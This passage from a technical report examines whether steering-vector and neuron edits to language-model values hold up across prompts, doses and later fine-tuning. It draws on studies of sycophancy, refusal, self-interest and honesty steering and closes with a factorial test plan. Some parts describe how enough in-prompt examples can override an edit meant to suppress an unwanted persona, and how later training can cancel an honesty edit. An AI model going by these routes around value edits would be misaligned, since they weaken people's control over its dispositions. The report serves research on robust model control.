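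This kind of pleiotropy may be easier to avoid than the genetic kind, because training can change the weights in many ways, while a gene variant comes with a given set of effects. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that models learn the broad change, which affects other dispositions too, because it is easier to reach through training than the narrow one. A narrow change may therefore exist even when ordinary training doesn't produce it. Finding it would require penalising changes in other dispositions, which again requires measuring them.

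### Whether this counts as editing values

The name "value editing" is in dispute. In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL by adding differences between activations, such as those for "Love" minus those for "Hate". They first called this "algebraic value editing". A critic objected that the name was pretentious because nobody knows what values are, and because the method only changes something that becomes active in certain contexts. Turner replied that he had phased out the name for that reason. The group now calls the method activation addition or activation engineering. Turner was unsure whether it changes only style or can switch a model's priorities on and off.

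This report defines values as dispositions, so an edit changes a value if it changes what the model favours across many situations. The studies of value neurons give limited evidence of such a change. Su and colleagues asked the model to imagine that it was a real person, so their scores may describe a character the model was playing. Yang and colleagues scored the model's advice to other people in single-turn conversations. A model that advises Hannah to become a partner may not pursue achievement when it carries out a task itself, and neither study tested whether it does.

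## Whether an edit holds in other contexts, at larger doses and after further training

The effects of several edits can add up exactly in one test and still vanish or reverse with a different prompt, a larger dose or further training. Each of these changes the background in which the edits act, much as a different genetic background changes the effect of a gene.

### When the prompt outweighs the edit

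Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then computed a direction in its activations for each Big Five trait. To test the extraversion direction, they asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As they raised the steering strength, the choices moved in steps from introverted to extraverted. But when the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. It also had little effect on open-ended tasks, such as describing a difficult decision, though they judged this by reading the answers rather than scoring them.

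The vector may have kept its full effect on the log-odds even when the choices stopped changing. Suppose the description adds 8 to the log-odds of an extraverted choice and the strongest negative steering subtracts 3. The total is 5, so the model still makes the extraverted choice 99% of the time. Frising and Balcells recorded only choices, so their result fits this additive explanation as well as it fits an interaction between the prompt and the vector.

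The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, in which steering and examples in the prompt add in log-odds, predicts how much text it takes to outweigh a vector. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the model switches to the persona in the examples:

N* = (−(am + b)/γ)^(1/(1 − α)).

For illustration, let a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the number of examples needed to bring out the persona is N* = (6 − 2m)². Without steering (m = 0), it takes 36 examples. Steering against the persona with m = −1 raises the number to 64. The predicted switching points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. Such an edit makes an unwanted persona harder to bring out, but a prompt with enough examples still does so.

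Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested whether vectors chosen on two-option questions also work in free writing. He used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and fixed the layer and strength of each vector before the test. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Not steered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
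| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose whichever way the vector pointed, perhaps because any push away from the model's normal state makes it less accurate. With 24 prompts per behaviour, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

An edit can also transfer only partly. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and applied them to questions about language research, and vice versa. The effect kept its intended sign in 14 of 16 cases. Vectors that had clearly worked on their own topic typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other. Subbiah and colleagues found that style vectors tuned on short questions often became weaker in emails and, especially, in summaries, but the vector for tweet-style writing became much stronger. An engineer therefore can't correct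 for a new context by assuming a fixed loss.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much steering effects vary from one prompt to another. They tested steering on 40 datasets of two-option questions, and in several it moved almost half the prompts away from the intended answer. Part of the reason was simply that some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "Yes" or was labelled with a particular letter, even though the training examples were balanced.

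Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering can be unreliable, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's output in the wrong direction on about a third of prompts, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

An edit's average effect hides the prompts on which the effect reverses. Suppose that each of two edits adds 2 to the log-odds on two thirds of prompts and subtracts 1 on the rest, and that the reversals are independent. Each edit has an average effect of 1, and both together have an average effect of 2. The edits don't interact on any prompt, so they pass every test of additivity. Yet their joint effect is 4 on four ninths of prompts, 1 on another four ninths and −2 on the remaining ninth. Pair tests of the edits will never detect this variation, because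 it comes from interactions between the edits and the prompt.

Braun and colleagues can partly predict which behaviours steering will change unreliably. Steering has larger effects, and less often has the opposite of the intended effect, when the activation differences averaged into the steering vector point in similar directions. When the differences vary widely in direction, their average represents few of them well. An engineer can measure this agreement before steering the model. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the failures to using a straight line to approximate a representation that is often not linear.

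A vector can work without frequent reversals. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) describes a vector that makes a model rely more on the information in its prompt. At a strength of 20, it helped on 10.2% of 137 questions and hurt on none. But these figures appear to count changed answers, whereas Braun and colleagues counted any movement of the logits, so the vector may have moved the logits the wrong way on some of the other questions without changing the answer.

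Intervening more often doesn't necessarily help. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports steering a model towards correct reasoning on 512 problems. Steering at several points in a solution changed more answers than steering once, but mainly increased the number that got worse.

A new instruction in the prompt can also change what a vector does. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged each behaviour, and compared each vector's effect with and without them. The rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in Llama 2 7B and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it does not normally show.

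### How far the dose can rise

Doubling the strength of an edit is the same as making the edit twice. A curved dose-response line is therefore an interaction of the edit with itself:

I = effect(2α) − 2 × effect(α).

Feng and colleagues measured trait scores from 0 to 100 at four strengths. These are some of the traits not yet described:

| Trait | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
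| Consistent | 27.2 | 51.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The dependable vector adds nothing because the model already scores near the ceiling. Feng and colleagues attribute the low scores for self-interest to safety training. However, each step up in dose multiplies the self-interest score by about 1.6, roughly as expected if steering added a constant amount to the log-odds of a rare behaviour. The trait may respond normally to steering but start from a very low level, in which case a higher dose would bring it out.

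They also report correlations above 0.9 between dose and questionnaire score for most traits, and describe the relationship as linear. But a high correlation is weak evidence that the relationship is linear. For example, the careless vector's scores at strengths 0, 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.92 with the dose, although most of the effect comes from the first unit.

The effect can shrink at higher doses. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 over all trials, compared with about 88 when they requested the behaviour in the prompt instead. That average includes many extreme doses, so it is a poor guide to coherence at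 a well-chosen dose. The strength at which scores peaked depended on the behaviour, and a few formatting styles kept improving at high strengths.

Raising the dose is also a poor solution for prompts where steering has little effect. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that ordinary strengths barely changed the output for about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 changed it for almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

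#### Finding the linear range

To find the range in which doses add, an engineer can measure the log-odds at evenly spaced strengths and look at what each extra unit contributes. Here is an invented example with a measurement error of about 0.05:

| Strength | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.45 | 1.70 | 1.60 |
| Added by the last unit | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.25 | −0.10 |

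The effect is linear only up to a dose of 3. A single straight line would fit all five points fairly well, but it would hide the bend. Tan and colleagues point out that a linear effect at small doses is not evidence about the effect at large ones.

The range has to hold in every context that matters. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) fits a separate slope over 11 steering strengths for each variation of a moral scenario. An engineer could do the same, then add a curved term to each fit and check whether the term improves the prediction.

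Random vectors of the same length are a necessary control. In *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a vector for rule-based moral reasoning, at a strength within its steady range, shifted the logit difference by an average of 1.72 in absolute value. Two random vectors shifted it by 0.78 and 0.64. The moral vector had a larger effect, but without this comparison, the size of its shift would not have shown that its direction mattered.

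Doses also need a common unit. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) describes a model whose activations are about 75 units long at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. The experimenters scaled their doses to this length, so the same settings gave a dose 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the output became incoherent. Raj reports each dose as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length, which makes doses easier to compare across layers and models.

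#### A limit on lost ability

By the time an edit makes a model's answers incoherent, it has usually done other damage too. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered answers with the lowest coherence scores were correct 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for those with the highest scores.

Raj therefore set a limit in advance. For each behaviour he chose the strongest effect that kept the loss on three standard ability tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then repeated the measurements on new questions. The effects on behaviour held up almost perfectly, with an average gain of 0.125 in the probability of the intended answer on the first questions and 0.124 on the new ones. The limits on lost ability held up less well:

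| Permitted loss | Vectors chosen | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass, a vector had to keep its effect on behaviour and stay within the limit even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. Raj notes that some vectors may therefore have failed at the 1-point limit because the tests had too few questions. Abilities outside the three tests were less well preserved. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though he used only 64 problems and most of the individual drops could have been due to chance.

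### Whether an edit survives further training

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has edited it. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions. They compared full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. These are the percentages of successful edits after 1,000 edits to each model:

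| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits to GPT-J but destroyed most of those to Llama 2, so an edit's durability in one model is a poor predictor of its durability in another. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can freely overwrite the directions AlphaEdit uses, because existing knowledge does not depend on them.

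Edited facts also seem more fragile than facts learned in a model's original training. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that GPT-2 XL retained about 80% of a set of original facts after editing, and fine-tuning hardly changed this figure. The model lost more of the edited facts, and the number lost depended on the editing method and the training data.

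The two studies had different results on whether freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning protects an edit. Wen and Zhang found that it helped, and when they trained only the last few of the model's 48 layers, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers without edits removed more edits than training all layers. Since the edited weights stayed the same, changes in the other layers must have undone their effect, so freezing an edit does not necessarily preserve the behaviour.

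#### Damage and compensation

These experiments edited facts that were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so nothing in the training favoured the old answers. Fine-tuning probably damaged the edits incidentally. Later training may work directly against an edit to a model's values. If an engineer makes a model more honest and later training rewards flattery, each training step will favour weight changes that offset the edit.

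Such compensation changes the weights during training, so restoring the ablated component doesn't undo it. Self-repair, by contrast, happens within a single forward pass and stops as soon as the component is restored.

Further training can cancel an edit's effect by making the edit itself ineffective or by shifting the rest of the model to offset it. An engineer could tell which happened by reversing the edit after training. Suppose an edit raises an honesty score from 50 to 70, and further training brings it back to 50. If reversing the edit leaves the score at 50, the edit no longer has an effect. If the score falls to 30, the edit was still adding its 20 points, and the rest of the model had shifted by 20 points in the other direction. In that case, removing the edit would leave the model less honest than it was at the start.

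### A test before relying on an edit

Suppose an engineer wants to edit 20 neurons. There are 190 pairs but 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty one. With 200 prompts for each combination and ten responses a second, the costs are:

| Test | Combinations | Responses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | 20 | 4,000 | 7 minutes |
| All pairs | 190 | 38,000 | 1 hour |
| A fractional factorial set | 512 | 102,400 | 3 hours |
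| The full edit | 1 | 200 | 20 seconds |
| Every subset | 1,048,576 | 209,715,200 | 243 days |

A fractional factorial design, a standard tool in statistics, tests a small, balanced selection of combinations. With three edits, A, B and C, the selection could be A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. Each edit is present in half of the runs, and each pair of edits occurs in all four states: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. The estimated effect of C is the average of the two runs with it minus the average of the two runs without it. The drawback of testing fewer combinations is that if A and B interact, half of their interaction ends up in the estimate for C.

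Larger selections avoid most of this confusion. For 20 edits, 512 well-chosen combinations separate all the single effects and pair interactions, so that only interactions among three or more edits can distort the estimates. This takes less than three times as many runs as testing the pairs directly, but each interaction is estimated by comparing four groups of 128 runs instead of four single runs. If the errors in different runs are independent, the estimate is about 11 times as precise. Each of the other edits is also present in about half of the runs, so the test conditions are closer to the full edit than when a pair is tested in an otherwise unedited model.

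The engineer should first choose doses within the linear range, then run the single edits and the factorial set, and use the results to predict the effect of the full edit. They must still test the full edit itself. If 11 of the neurons can replace one another, the loss occurs only when all 11 are off. That happens in only about one random combination in 2,000, so the 512 combinations will probably miss it. Subtracting the sum of the single effects from the measured effect of the full edit gives the total of all the interactions, of every order, and requires only 200 more responses.

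The engineer should next follow Raj's procedure and freeze the edit before testing it in new contexts. If the engineer adjusts the edit after every failure, those contexts become part of the tuning and can no longer show whether the edit generalises. Good test contexts include a prompt that asks for the opposite behaviour, a long conversation, free writing and a task in which the model has to act on the value. For each context, the engineer should record the average effect and the share of prompts on which the edit shifts behaviour the wrong way. If this happens on none of 200 prompts, the true share is probably below 1.5%.

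Finally, the engineer should measure dispositions and abilities that the edit was not meant to change, rather than infer side effects from the angle between steering vectors. Across 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour affects another, Raj found a rank correlation of only 0.29 between the cosine of two vectors and the side effect, and the size of the cosine hardly predicted the size of the side effect.

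Testing ten new contexts and ten other dispositions, each with and without the edit, takes 8,000 responses, or about 13 minutes, so the engineer can repeat both tests after every round of further training.
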